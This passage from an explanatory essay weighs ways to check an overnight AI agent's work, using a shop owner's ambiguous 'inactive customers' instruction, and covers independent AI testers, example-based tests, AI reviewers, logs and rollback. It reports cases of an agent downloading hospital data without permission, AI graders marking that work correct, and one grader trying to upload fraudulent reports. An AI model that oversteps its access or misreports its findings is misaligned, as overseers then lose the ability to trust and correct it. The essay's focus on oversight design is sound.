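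Having a second AI write the test from the owner's original words helps in some cases. Suppose each AI has a 30% chance of taking "inactive" to mean logins, and otherwise correctly takes it to mean purchases. If the two always read it the same way, as two copies of one model might, the misreading goes unnoticed 30% of the time. If their readings are independent, both are wrong only 9% of the time. They disagree in another 42% of cases, so the test fails and shows that the instruction is ambiguous. The failure doesn't show which reading is right, because the agent has misread the owner in half of these cases and the second AI has in the other half. If nobody can settle it until morning, the agent at least has a useful question to save until then.

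The owner can do better by leaving examples along with the rule. She needs only two of the four customers in the first table, Ben and Carla, who should both stay on the active list.

| What happened to them | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The agent archived only Ben | It misread "inactive" |
| The agent archived both | It reversed the comparison |
| The agent archived only Carla | It made both mistakes |
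| The agent archived neither | Neither of these mistakes |

This test doesn't have the same gap as her instruction, because she bases it on what she knows about two people. It also distinguishes the two kinds of failure, which she could not have done by finding Ben in the archive. But she has to think of the right customers before she leaves, and the test covers only the mistakes she has in mind. The wedding planner would still be archived, and so would Ben if the agent made an exception for the two test customers and archived everybody else like them.

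### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can stay all night and read much more than the owner would. If it caught and fixed half the faults at each of the ten steps as they happened, the job would succeed about 86% of the time, the same as if she were there. It would also limit how far each fault spread, which a morning review cannot do.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives some reason for optimism. For each failed run, Claude judged which safeguards could have detected the error and responded to it.

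| Safeguard | Share of the failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents didn't use | 74% |
| Fixing the task's terms and limits at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the actual files or websites before acting | 43% |
| Rules for stopping when the work stalls | 40% |
| Recording where each stored fact came from | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
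| Tests | 21% |

The study lists the independent judge separately from human review, so the judge is presumably another AI. By these estimates, an AI reviewer would help with more than twice as many failures as a human reviewer would. But the estimates are one AI's opinions about what might have helped. Nobody reran the tasks with a reviewer, and a reviewer can still ignore the right evidence when it has it, as the agents in these runs did.

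There is less evidence from actual work. In the X-ray experiments described in the last section, the agents caught many of their team's errors, which supports AI review. But they were not a complete replacement for the person, who tended to notice a different kind of error.

OpenAI has also disclosed less encouraging cases. Forlini describes one in which an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission. The AI grader assessing its answers didn't consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the responses correct. In October, another of OpenAI's AI graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that when a scoring program misses cheating during training, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time.

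The hospital case also shows that a reviewer needs to be told what to look for. A grader that checks whether an answer about hospital beds is correct may do that well and still overlook how the agent got the data. The owner would need to tell a reviewer to check both the archive and everything the agent did to produce it. It would also help to give the reviewer the purpose of the job and her examples, because a reviewer that has only the agent's summary of the instruction will judge the work by the agent's interpretation.

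### Logs and undo

A log keeps the evidence until somebody can read it, which preserves some of the owner's ability to catch mistakes but doesn't reduce the delay. OpenAI had records of the Medicare breach from the start. According to Information Age, OpenAI found the incident through a review that went back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Nobody can read that many, so people need something to direct them to the right one. In the shop, an automatic message to the owner's phone whenever the agent archives more than fifty customers would help her more than a complete log that she plans to read at the weekend.

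Undo works best on records. If the owner finds Ben in the archive, she can restore him without knowing whether the agent misread her or reversed the comparison. But she needs to know which it was before she lets the agent try again. Many systems can return an agent to an earlier point in its work and restart it from there. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that this would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task as the agents had received it, or a rule about when to stop, so the restarted agents would have made the same mistake.

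Restarting can also cause new harm. The same study cites research showing that a restored agent may repeat completed actions, including payments. If the owner restores her agent to its midnight state without changing anything else, it may again archive the same people by login date and send a second letter to everyone who received the first.
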